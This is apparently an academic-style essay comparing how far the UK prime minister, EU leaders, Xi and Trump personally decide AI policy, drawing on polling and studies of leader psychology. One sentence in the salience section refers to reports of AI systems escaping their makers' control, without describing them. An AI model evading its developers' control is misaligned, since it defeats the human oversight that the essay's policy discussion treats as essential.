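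The reorganization only partly centralized AI policy. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that other AI work went to the business and culture departments, and that it wasn't clear how much of that work the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee from day to day. British prime ministers can rearrange departments largely on their own authority, so the reorganization was probably Burnham's choice, although the official announcement would credit him whether or not it was. He had not yet shown much interest in deciding AI policy himself when he moved it closer to his office.

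By the autumn he was interested. He told his party's conference that AI would be "centre stage" when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that an international agreement should have four guardrails: people must be able to control AI systems, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve good ends. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind himself two days earlier, and would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

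In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham says that the guardrails came from talks with the companies, other leaders and the AI Security Institute. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, noted that they echoed a report he and other MPs had published two weeks before. Burnham also read out a letter in which the institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. He had received the letter only the day before, so it can't have started his interest, but he had already been talking to the institute.

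Burnham credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding the institute. Bednar and Lewis argued that presidents neglect agency capacity because a successor may get the benefit, and Burnham did benefit from the institute. He could not have judged for himself how close AI was to improving itself without human help, but a government body could advise him, so he didn't have to rely on the companies alone.

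Ministers have spoken for the government on whether to pass an AI law, the decision that would bind companies most. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at Labour's conference in September that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan also claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, which a lawyer at the firm CMS called an overstatement. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a different argument on 7 December, saying that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

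British ministers must defend the government's agreed position in public, so these statements don't show who chose it. Burnham may have decided against a law, accepted his ministers' view or not yet made up his mind. His own proposals are about international agreement, which a prime minister can pursue without a bill.

### What the European Council spends its time on

The EU divides executive power between two bodies. The European Council brings together the 27 national leaders several times a year to set the EU's direction. The European Commission, a standing body with its own president and civil service, proposes laws and enforces many of them.

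EU leaders publish written conclusions after their formal meetings, which gives researchers an unusually good record of what they discussed. Alexandrova, Carammia, Princen and Timmermans (2014) used this record to trace the leaders' agenda from 1975 to 2012, and found that they went from picking a few subjects to routinely monitoring many. But Alexandrova found in *What is your focus?* that they concentrate on fields where the EU has mostly non-binding tools, such as foreign affairs, social policy and the overall economy, while the Commission is more active in other fields.

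EU leaders leave most EU lawmaking alone. Minetto and Reh (2025), in *The European Council*, checked the leaders' conclusions for references to every law passed under the EU's ordinary procedure since 1999. The conclusions referred to about 20 percent of the laws, especially those that redistribute money, give the EU new powers or respond to a crisis. When the leaders do take up a law, they get involved at every stage. The method doesn't capture what leaders do at home, where a prime minister can instruct the national minister who negotiates the text in Brussels.

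Alexandrova, in *Explaining political attention allocation with the help of issue character*, starts from the idea that how people define an issue largely determines how much of the agenda it can fill. People can define AI as a question of product safety, which is ordinary work for the Commission, or of Europe's economic strength, the kind of subject leaders discuss.

### Dublin and the AI Act

The AI Act is mostly product-safety law. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation before she became Commission president in 2019, and in October 2020 the national leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI. That puts both at step 2. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators from the member states and the European Parliament added them later.

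Emmanuel Macron, the French president, came close to taking a personal role in AI policy. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI with codes of conduct. When negotiators agreed on binding rules, Macron publicly criticised the deal. It isn't clear whether he or his ministers had chosen the French position.

EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI strategy in Dublin on 13 November 2026, more than two years after the AI Act became law. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, chose the subject, citing the pace of AI development, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). The guests on the programme were Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI, as Xinhua's *EU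 leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) reported.

Much of the talk was about money and independence from foreign technology. Von der Leyen described plans for seven large computing centres, costing about €30 billion, and estimated that Europe's wider technological ambitions needed at least €500 billion. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed safety, and that Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation. The leaders will return to AI in February 2027. Their discussion fits Minetto and Reh's finding that leaders take up matters that involve money. The informal meeting produced no public instruction on how to supervise any model.

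The EU treaties bar heads of government from legislating through the European Council and forbid members of the Commission to take instructions from any government. The AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

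In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the national leaders have given away formal authority, whereas leaders who leave a decision to an agency can still overrule it. A leader who objects to a fine can lobby the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, or go to court, but can't have it lifted as Trump did with the ban on ZTE. She could influence an enforcement decision, but the commissioners take formal decisions together and specialists in the Commission's AI Office do the technical work.

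### How Xi's attention reaches the ministries

China's leaders often act by writing comments, known as *pishi*, on internal reports sent up by officials, researchers and state media journalists. *A Unique Pattern of Policymaking in China's Authoritarian Regime* (Tsai, 2015) describes how these comments can put a neglected problem on the agenda. A *pishi* can range from a mark showing that the leader has read the report, which is step 0 or 1 on the involvement scale, to a detailed order, which may be step 4. Knowing that a *pishi* exists therefore reveals little about the leader's involvement without its wording, which usually stays secret.

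Even a clear order from a head of government may not be carried out. In 2014 Xi wrote an instruction about illegal villas in the Qinling mountains near Xi'an. Local officials counted 202 and reported the matter as settled. Xi issued five more instructions over the next four years, and Beijing sent an inspection team, before the authorities dealt with more than 1,000 villas. This account comes from state television, which had a strong reason to blame local officials rather than Xi. Still, the story is embarrassing for such a powerful leader. The episode resembles Howard Lutnick's reported delays over chip controls.

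Party commissions are a more regular channel. They bring senior officials from different ministries together under a top leader, and their offices follow up between meetings. Xi chairs the commission for internet affairs. Its office and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that leads on AI rules, are the same organization under two names. Xi can therefore pass his wishes to the regulator without going through the government's ordinary hierarchy, but the arrangement doesn't show how often he does so.

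### Xi's record on AI

Xi's clearest public statements on AI come from study sessions of the Politburo, the party's group of about two dozen top leaders. An expert gives a lecture, and Xi then makes a speech that officials treat as guidance. AI was the subject in October 2018 and April 2025. At the second session he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, faster work on AI laws, and systems to warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Six months later the national legislature added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. These speeches are step 2, and aides and ministries probably drafted much of them.

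Xi has been more specific abroad. In October 2023 he announced a Chinese initiative on global AI governance. In November 2024 he and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials surely prepared the wording, but a commitment about nuclear weapons needs the leader's consent.

Xi's influence on AI policy at home is hard to trace, as the rules on generative AI show. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a strict draft that would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. Later that month the Politburo, meeting under Xi, called for attention to both the development of general-purpose AI and its risks. The final rules, which the Cyberspace Administration issued in July with six other government bodies, required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data, and exempted systems not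 offered to the public.

The timing is consistent with a signal from the top leadership. But companies and scholars had also objected to the draft, and several of the six bodies are responsible for economic growth or technology. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes Xi and party ideology as one of several layers that shape a rule, along with events, expert debate and the bureaucracy.

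In China, specialists settle the details. A technical document from February 2024 sets a minimum of 2,000 questions for companies' test banks and a pass rate of 90 percent for a sample of a model's answers. Nothing suggests that Xi chose either number.

### Is the American pattern general?

Heads of government decide part of AI policy themselves. In all four systems, leaders have set aims for AI, and specialists or ministers have written nearly all the technical content. Biden, Starmer and Xi look similar on the scale, although their powers differ greatly.

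Trump made decisions about particular companies and products, which no leader in the other three systems is documented as having done. Trump set a price for selling one type of chip to China and barred one supplier from the government. Burnham phoned company heads, but he asked them to be open and offered his institute's help. In the EU, the law reserves such decisions for the Commission. Biden had most of the same powers as Trump and isn't known to have used them this way, so the difference may be due more to Trump than to the presidency.

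Other leaders also have fewer such decisions to make. Most leading developers and chip designers are American, and a US president can influence them through export licences and government contracts. A British prime minister who wanted to restrict a new American model could at most keep it out of Britain, which is close to the outcome Reynolds fears. Low scores outside the United States may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity as well as a willingness to delegate.

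Differences in evidence also exaggerate the contrast. Leaks, lawsuits and Trump's own posts exposed his part in several decisions within months. British Cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, and Chinese leaders' comments may never become public. The low scores are most reliable for the EU, where they are based on law, and least reliable for China, where Xi could have decided much without leaving any public trace.

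## Is AI policy moving to the leader, and is salience the reason?

On public evidence, Donald Trump has personally decided more AI matters than Joe Biden did, but no more in 2026 than in 2025. Other senior officials made more AI decisions in 2026 than in 2025. The table sorts the main American decisions by the president's step on the involvement scale and counts each order in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic separately.

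| Period | Main decisions | Step 3 or 4 | Possibly step 3 or 4 | Step 2 or below on public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2026 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

Biden's two entries are his AI safety order and his chip controls. Trump personally made three decisions in 2025, all about chips for China: resuming sales of the H20, taking a share of the revenue and approving the H200. In 2026 he banned Anthropic from the government, postponed the order on model testing and backed action against Chinese companies' access to chips. His decisions spread to new subjects but did not become more frequent.

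The federal government also had more to decide about AI in 2026. According to PYMNTS, Trump spent 2025 and the first months of 2026 mostly keeping the government out of the AI industry, until powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI prompted an abrupt change. Most of the resulting decisions went to people such as Scott Bessent, Howard Lutnick and Pete Hegseth.

These counts are rough. Treating the Pentagon dispute as two decisions, Trump's ban and everything Hegseth did, would cut the 2026 total from 16 to 13. Reporting bias matters more, and it could exaggerate the difference between the two presidents. Trump announces decisions in posts and his officials leak against one another, whereas Biden could have chosen a chip threshold in a meeting that nobody has described. But reporters covered AI policy more closely in 2026 and probably picked up minor decisions they would have missed in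 2023, which makes Trump's share of the 2026 decisions look smaller. With only two presidents to compare, anything else that changed in January 2025 could explain the difference.

Trump's September 2026 accord with AI companies is weak evidence that AI policy is moving to the leader. ABC News notes that the leading companies also made voluntary safety promises under Biden.

### How much voters care about AI

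Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In April, 1 percent of respondents named it, and less than half a percent did in every other month from January to July (Gallup 2026). Half a percent of July's sample of about 1,200 adults is six people. That month 28 percent named the government and 11 percent named the cost of living or inflation.

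The question probably understates concern about AI. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment", and someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may answer "inflation". The share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the same year.

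More people choose AI as an important issue when pollsters put it on a list, and more still when they can pick many issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) let voters choose two issues. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to guess voters' top three. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports two October polls, one by Gallup and one by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Both let people call any number of issues important.

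| Date in 2026 | Source | What people could say about AI | Share | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | Gallup | Most important problem, in their own words | 1% or less | Government, 28% in July |
| April | Punchbowl News | One of voters' top three issues, as guessed by congressional staff | 6% | Cost of living, 93% |
| June | Echelon Insights | Biggest or second-biggest issue | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
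| 8–12 October | EconoTimes, from AP-NORC | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| 1–19 October | EconoTimes, from Gallup | Data-centre construction "extremely important" to their vote | 30% | Iran war, 47% |

The jump from 4 percent in June to 35 percent in October is therefore probably due mostly to the different questions. Gallup's question, the only one here with monthly figures, shows no rise between January and July. Other evidence suggests a longer trend, though. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues early in the year but found that its importance had grown more over the previous twelve months than that of any other issue.

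People can also agree about AI without giving it much weight. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 91 percent called AI guardrails important and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers and keeping AI under human control a priority. But only about a third called AI one of the most important issues for their vote.

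AI figured in the midterm elections of 3 November mainly through data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most important issue. Large majorities didn't want one built in their community. Most of those opposed voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby. A month earlier, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues had found in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) that 61 percent of voters disliked elected officials who supported local data centres, while 8 percent liked them. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

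### Whether salience came first

Trump made most of his personal decisions on AI before the public cared much about it. He reopened H20 sales and settled the fee in the summer of 2025. That November, anger about data centres and electricity bills helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey, the first electoral signs of an AI backlash that Fortune (2025) describes. The H200 decision followed in December, and a few weeks later AI was still near the bottom of Blue Rose Research's list. Fewer than one American in 200 named technology as the top problem when Trump banned Anthropic in February 2026 and when he postponed the testing order in May.

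Only the chip decision of 5 November came after the midterms, which were two days earlier. Trump had reportedly approved similar action before them, in May and August.

Salience grew during 2025, so Trump may have expected it to keep growing. Salience may also have affected his public appearances more than his decisions. He hosted the company leaders on 29 September and announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, in the last weeks of the campaign. But both events followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, which could have worried both the public and the White House. A monthly count of news stories, like the one Eshbaugh-Soha and Peake used for clean air, would show whether coverage usually rose before or after Trump acted.

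### Six explanations

Each explanation predicts which AI decisions a president should make personally and when the shift should have begun.

| Explanation | Decisions the president should make | When the shift should begin |
|---|---|---|
| Public salience | Those voters care about most, such as data centres | After public concern rises |
| A president who centralizes everything | Technical matters of all kinds, not only AI | January 2025 |
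| Security and rivalry with China | Chip exports, military use, models that can hack | By 2022, under Biden |
| Company heads with direct access | Those that company heads bring to the president | When they gain access |
| Weak agencies | Those that the responsible agency can't judge | When models outgrow the agency |
| Deadlock between factions | Those on which senior advisers disagree | Whenever they disagree |

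Public salience is a poor explanation for the timing of Trump's involvement, and for the subjects he has chosen. Data centres are the AI issue voters care about most, but local governments decide most questions about where to build them. Few voters follow chip exports, where Trump has been most active. He also hasn't moved in the direction voters prefer. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, published on Schneier on Security, cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. Trump nonetheless signed an order against state AI laws that December, which was an industry priority.

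A politician can respond to a salient issue without following majority opinion, for instance by trying to change that opinion. Trump had some reason to be seen working on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a September poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle it, the party's only good result in that survey. But his overall approval was 30 percent by early October, the lowest of his second term. If Canes-Wrone and de Marchi are right that popularity helps presidents with salient, complex bills, he had little to gain from taking AI to Congress.

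**A president who centralizes power across the government** fits the timing much better. In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent regulatory agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. It also makes the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on executive branch employees. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, one of those agencies. The White House has therefore gained control in other fields as well as AI.

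But the order mostly gives work to the White House budget office and government lawyers, so it explains why policy moves to the centre but not why Trump himself sets a price for a chip. His habit of making deals himself explains that better, and it also extends beyond AI. He has set and reset tariff rates, and in 2025 his administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel after he met its chief executive. His reversal of the ZTE ban in 2018 is especially useful evidence because it came years before frontier AI was a political issue. These are prominent examples, however, and nobody knows how many technical decisions in other fields never reached him. Even in AI he doesn't decide everything. Nothing public suggests that he chose the tests for new models or had any part in removing the testing centre's director.

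**Security and rivalry with China** explain which subjects reach the president. Four of Trump's six personal decisions concerned chips for Chinese companies, and a fifth concerned a military supplier. Presidents also have more legal power to act alone in these fields. But Biden, who faced the same rival and considered advanced chips vital to security, apparently left the thresholds to the Commerce Department. And if security had driven the H20 and H200 decisions, Trump would probably have tightened the controls rather than sold permission to export.

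Company heads with direct access lobbied Trump before the H20 sales resumed and before he postponed the testing order. They didn't always win, and they didn't all want the same thing. In November Trump backed tighter chip controls, against Nvidia's interest, after Elon Musk argued for them. Many in the industry had no such influence. In June some representatives were afraid to ask the White House about its policy in case it responded with export controls, and one adviser to leading developers told Politico they were "walking on eggshells". Causation may also run the other way, since executives have most reason to build ties with a president who already makes the decisions himself.

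**Weak agencies** explain the involvement of Trump's senior officials better than they explain his own. The government's testing centre, CAISSI, is small and has no permanent director. Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser who complained that the government lacked experts, said that the government's actions in June 2026 had led to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a superior will look into a matter more closely when the agency knows less. But when officials blocked Anthropic's models, Bessent, Lutnick and Susie Wiles were the superiors who stepped in, and Trump had no visible role. He was most active on chips, where the Commerce Department has long had specialists.

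The best single comparison supports **deadlock between factions** as an explanation. On 21 May Trump personally stopped an order on testing frontier models. On 12 June his officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two such models, apparently without needing a decision from him. The technical questions were similar, public interest can't have changed much and the security stakes were, if anything, higher in June. But his advisers were split in May, whereas the senior officials involved in June seem to have agreed. The split between Bessent and Lutnick over chips in November also ended in the Oval Office. The same difference separated Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb from George W. Bush's reliance on his advisers in the 2008 bank rescue.

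The June decision was also more urgent, which may be why it didn't reach Trump, or he may have approved it in an unreported phone call. Deadlock doesn't explain every case either, as no public evidence shows that his advisers were divided over the H20 fee or the ban on Anthropic. Both look more like the ZTE reversal, in which he acted on his own view of a deal or a dispute. Trump is also partly responsible for the divisions, because he appointed people who disagree about regulation and let them compete. Curi describes their camps as "competing fiefdoms".

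### Why theory gives little guidance on AI

Frontier AI is technically complex, and at least some of it is salient. Neither Gormley's typology nor Aghion and Tirole's model clearly predicts who will decide an issue that is both.

Aghion and Tirole's model is also very sensitive in the middle of its range. In the earlier worked example, the leader's stake is half the cost of learning about the issue, and the leader learns the options with a probability of 0.29. If the stake is 40 percent higher, the probability rises to 0.48. If the cost of learning is also 40 percent higher, it falls back to 0.29. Predicting who will decide would require measuring both the stake and the cost fairly precisely, and polls differ on whether 1 percent or 35 percent of Americans consider AI a leading issue.

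AI may be better treated as several issues. Data centres are salient, and voters can judge them without much expertise. Chip thresholds are technical and obscure, so the common view implies that the Commerce Department would set them. Trump's involvement in chip exports is therefore a clearer counterexample to that view than his involvement in AI generally. The model can still explain his involvement if chips matter a great deal to him, whatever voters think, or if he made the subject easier to learn by reducing it to a buyer and a percentage. But inferring his priorities from these decisions would be circular, a problem Krasner's argument shares. His earlier record on trade with China is better evidence because it predates the decisions.

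### What would separate the explanations

The earliest test is the Super Intelligence Force's report, due in early February 2027. If Trump settles only the points the force's members dispute, that would support the deadlock explanation. If he rewrites a proposal they all back, his own habits would be the better explanation.

A stronger testing agency would also help show why Bessent and Wiles handle individual models. Suppose Congress gave CAISI a budget as large as its British counterpart's, and the centre got a permanent director. If Bessent and Wiles are stepping in because the centre is weak, they should start to leave more of that work to it. If they don't, they more likely want control.

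A fall in public interest in AI would test the salience explanation, provided AI remained important to security. If voters' concern draws Trump in, his involvement should fall too. A rise in interest would be a weaker test, because another alarming incident could increase both public concern and the security stakes, and because Trump's own actions attract coverage, which could itself raise interest.

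If the next president, who takes office in January 2029, also sets chip prices and bans individual suppliers, the cause is probably the subject itself or the powers of the office. If such decisions stop while China remains a rival and voters still worry about AI, Trump himself was probably the main cause. The new president will also bring new advisers, so this test can't fully separate Trump's habits from the divisions among his staff.

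Researchers can compare AI with other technical fields before then. They could draw a random sample of decisions from 2025 and 2026 in fields such as drug approval, aviation safety and nuclear power, and rate Trump's part in each on the involvement scale. If he personally made these decisions as often as he made those on AI, AI's salience would explain little of his involvement in AI policy.

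## Does a leader's psychology matter more when the leader decides?

A leader's psychology shapes policy only if the outcome would have been different had the leader acted differently, and if another person in the same post would have acted differently. The political scientist Fred Greenstein set out these two tests in 1967. Both apply to Donald Trump's involvement in AI, because several explanations for it point to Trump himself and may suggest that a president's psychology now matters more to AI policy than it used to.

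Psychology here covers temperament, such as a need for control or a tolerance of risk, as well as beliefs and experience. The effects of temperament and beliefs are easy to confuse. Barack Obama reversed George W. Bush's stem cell policy within two months of taking office, so it mattered who was president. But the two men's different beliefs about embryos can explain the reversal without any difference in temperament.

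The involvement scale covers only Greenstein's first question. Harry Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb (step 3), but most politicians who might have been president in January 1950 would probably have done the same, because the Soviet Union had recently tested its first atomic bomb and the Joint Chiefs were in favour.

In 1976 Margaret Hermann, who studied the personalities of political leaders, proposed conditions under which personality is more likely to show in policy. Three of them are relevant to technical issues.

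| Condition | Why a new technical issue may meet it | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is interested | The issue touches something the leader already cares about, such as trade | The leader finds the subject dull and leaves it to others |
| The situation is ambiguous | There are few precedents, and experts disagree about the risks | Experts agree, which leaves one obvious choice |
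| The leader is free to act | Few laws or routines cover the subject yet | Only specialists can turn the leader's wish into a workable rule |

Ambiguity doesn't always give a leader's personality more influence. A leader who can't judge the options may defer to an expert who can, and the expert's leanings then shape the decision. If the experts disagree, the leader has to choose with little to go on except instinct and prior beliefs. Deadlock among advisers may therefore both bring a decision to the leader and give the leader's psychology more influence over it.

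### How far temperament can move a policy

Suppose a cautious leader and a bold one would set a policy ten points apart on a scale of 0 to 100 if they chose it themselves. If officials would choose the same policy under either leader, the expected gap is ten points multiplied by *p*, the probability that the leader chooses. In the worked example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, *p* was 0.04, 0.29 or 0.78, which gives an expected gap of 0.4, 2.9 or 7.8 points.

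Some gap may remain even when officials decide, because they try to write what the leader will accept. If that gap is two points, the expected gap becomes 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

| Probability that the leader chooses | Expected gap if officials ignore the leader's temperament | Expected gap if officials partly adapt to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.29 | 2.9 points | 4.3 points |
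| 0.78 | 7.8 points | 8.2 points |

Temperament matters more in both columns when the leader decides more often, but the difference between the rows is much smaller once officials adapt. In the top row, their adaptation accounts for over four-fifths of the gap.

The calculation treats *p* as the same for both leaders, although temperament may affect *p* too. In *The President and His Inner Circle* (2001), Thomas Preston scored presidents' traits from their unscripted interview answers and compared the scores with archival evidence of how they worked. He argued that presidents with a strong need for power keep more decisions for themselves and delegate less, and that presidents with experience of a subject rely less on advisers. Lyndon Johnson, for instance, wanted control in every area but relied more on advisers in foreign affairs, which he knew far less about than domestic policy.

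If leaders differ in how often they delegate, a forecast based only on what each leader wants can rank their policies in the wrong order. Suppose officials would set the policy at 50, a cautious leader at 60 and a bold leader at 70. If each leader has a 0.78 probability of deciding personally, the policy averages 57.8 under the cautious leader and 65.6 under the bold one. If the bold leader delegates more and has only a 0.29 probability of deciding, the average under that leader falls to 55.8, below the cautious leader's 57.8.

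The effect of temperament is also harder to detect when leaders are rarely involved. If other influences make policies vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher would need roughly 60 decisions under each leader to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 7.8 points. A gap of 2.9 points would take about 430 decisions, and one of 0.4 points about 22,500. Studies that mix decisions leaders made with ones they only signed may therefore find no effect, even if temperament strongly affects the decisions leaders made themselves.

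### When leaders die in office

The cleanest evidence that individual leaders matter comes from sudden deaths in office, because the timing of a heart attack, for example, is close to random. Elections and coups often follow economic trouble, so the economy may change afterwards for reasons unrelated to the new leader. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) identified 105 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated and others for whom they couldn't measure the effect on growth, which left 57 deaths from illness or accident.

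For each death they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Good leaders may follow bad ones or the reverse, so they looked for unusually large changes in either direction. The variance of the change in growth should be

2*σ*²/*T* + 2*θ*²(1 − *ρ*),

where *σ* is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, *T* is five years, *θ* is the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality, and *ρ* is the correlation in quality between a leader and the successor. If leaders make no difference, *θ* is zero and only the first term remains. The variance was in fact 31 percent higher than the first term alone. With *σ* at about six percentage points and *ρ* at zero, *θ* comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a very large effect. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with the dates moved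 back five or six years, it found nothing unusual, as it should.

The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. Inflation also changed after the deaths of autocrats, but not after those of democratic leaders. The evidence on taxes, spending and trade was ambiguous.

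This evidence is weaker for democracies than it looks, because the sample includes only about 22 democratic leaders and economic growth is hard for a leader to shift. A president could rewrite every export control without visibly changing national income. When a leader dies, temperament, beliefs and competence also change all at once, and often the advisers do too. The study therefore shows that some leaders matter, but not which of their qualities matter.

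### Experience and the two Iraq wars

Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, isolated the president's foreign policy experience by comparing the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Many of the same seasoned advisers, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, served both presidents. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. His son, George W. Bush, had almost no foreign policy experience.

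Saunders argues that a leader's experience affects advisers in three ways. Advisers to an experienced leader expect informed questions, so they check their own work first. Advisers to a novice can be confident that nobody will overrule them, so they may take bigger risks and gather information only on the part of the problem that interests them. A novice also finds it harder to hear out a respected dissenter, because open disagreement with that person could confirm the leader's inexperience.

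In October 1990 Defense Secretary Cheney and Powell questioned at length a plan to attack Iraqi forces before it went to President George H. W. Bush. Cheney concluded that Bush had to understand the risks step by step. Bush and his national security adviser then asked many questions and decided that the military was not ready. On 5 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush asked about postwar plans. General Tommy Franks answered that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, and Bush hardly pursued the matter.

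The comparison is imperfect because the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the two wars, and because officials who wanted the second war had reasons not to look closely at its drawbacks. Saunders accepts that such motives played a part. By 2007, when the younger Bush was deciding whether to send more troops to Iraq, he questioned his advisers much more and overruled powerful opponents. Six years of experience can explain that change more easily than a fixed temperament can.

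The argument also adds to Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a leader who makes enough effort learns the options. Saunders borrows from Steven Callander's model of delegation to experts, in which an official can make the leader as well informed as any expert on a simple subject by passing on one missing fact. A briefing can't do this when the subject is complex, which protects the official from being overruled. Expertise also transfers poorly between subjects. In a well-known experiment, even chess masters struggled when the pieces stood in random positions. A president with long experience of trade negotiations may therefore be well prepared to bargain over the price of a chip but no better prepared than anyone else to judge whether a model is safe to release.

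### The advisers' own leanings

If leaders depend on advisers, the advisers' psychology may matter more than the leader's. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used a Cold War survey of foreign policy elites to learn which backgrounds went with hawkish views, meaning readiness to use or threaten force. They then estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was from biographical details such as party, education and military service. They also classified 950 decisions about adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, such as threats or military deployments, and the rest were cooperative.

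More hawkish advisers were associated with a greater number of conflictual decisions. For a formal meeting under Dwight Eisenhower, the expected number of such decisions was 0.13 with the least hawkish group of advisers and 0.41 with the most hawkish. Varying the president's own hawkishness from lowest to highest changed the expected number only from 0.25 to 0.26.

This counts against the idea that a leader's personality matters more when the leader decides, since the president had approved every decision counted. But the study covers only eight presidents, and Eisenhower accounts for part of the result because he scored as fairly dovish but made many conflictual decisions. Biography is also an imprecise measure of temperament, since two people with similar careers get similar scores however differently they think. Such errors tend to average out over a thousand advisers but not over eight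 presidents, so the finding about advisers is much firmer than the one about presidents.

Personality seems to predict which side people take in an argument. Etheredge (1978), in *Personality Effects on American Foreign Policy, 1898–1968*, examined 49 disagreements among American leaders over the use of force and 13 over whether to include other countries in cooperation. How the leaders treated others in their personal relations predicted the direction of the disagreement in more than 75 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Because the study covered only disagreements, it doesn't show how often circumstances leave room for more than one view, or whose view becomes policy.

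None of these studies scores how involved the leader was in each decision. A direct test would be to place each decision on the involvement scale and check whether the leader's traits, measured separately, predicted policy better at steps 3 and 4 than at step 1. The meeting records that Jost and colleagues assembled would be a good starting point, because they often show who proposed what.

### Selection, circumstances and circular reasoning

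Parties and voters choose leaders, which narrows the range of temperaments that reach office. In Jones and Olken's formula, a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.8 between one leader and the next cuts the leaders' contribution to the variance by four-fifths, however powerful each leader is. Voters may also choose a hawk because the times are dangerous, and the effects of the danger are then attributed to the leader's temperament. Studying deaths in office helps with this misattribution, since the deaths don't depend on the state of the country, but it doesn't widen the range of successors.

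Advisers frame the options, but leaders appoint the advisers. Krasner would count the advisers' influence as indirectly the president's own. But Jost and colleagues found that advisers' hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, so presidents were not simply appointing people like themselves.

Robert Jervis raised a broader doubt in a 2013 article, asking whether leaders matter and how anyone would know. Circumstances can push very different people towards the same policy, so judging one leader's influence requires comparing what that leader did with what other plausible holders of the post would have done. Joe Biden and Trump both restricted chip sales to China, for example, but only Trump offered to allow some sales in exchange for a share of the revenue.

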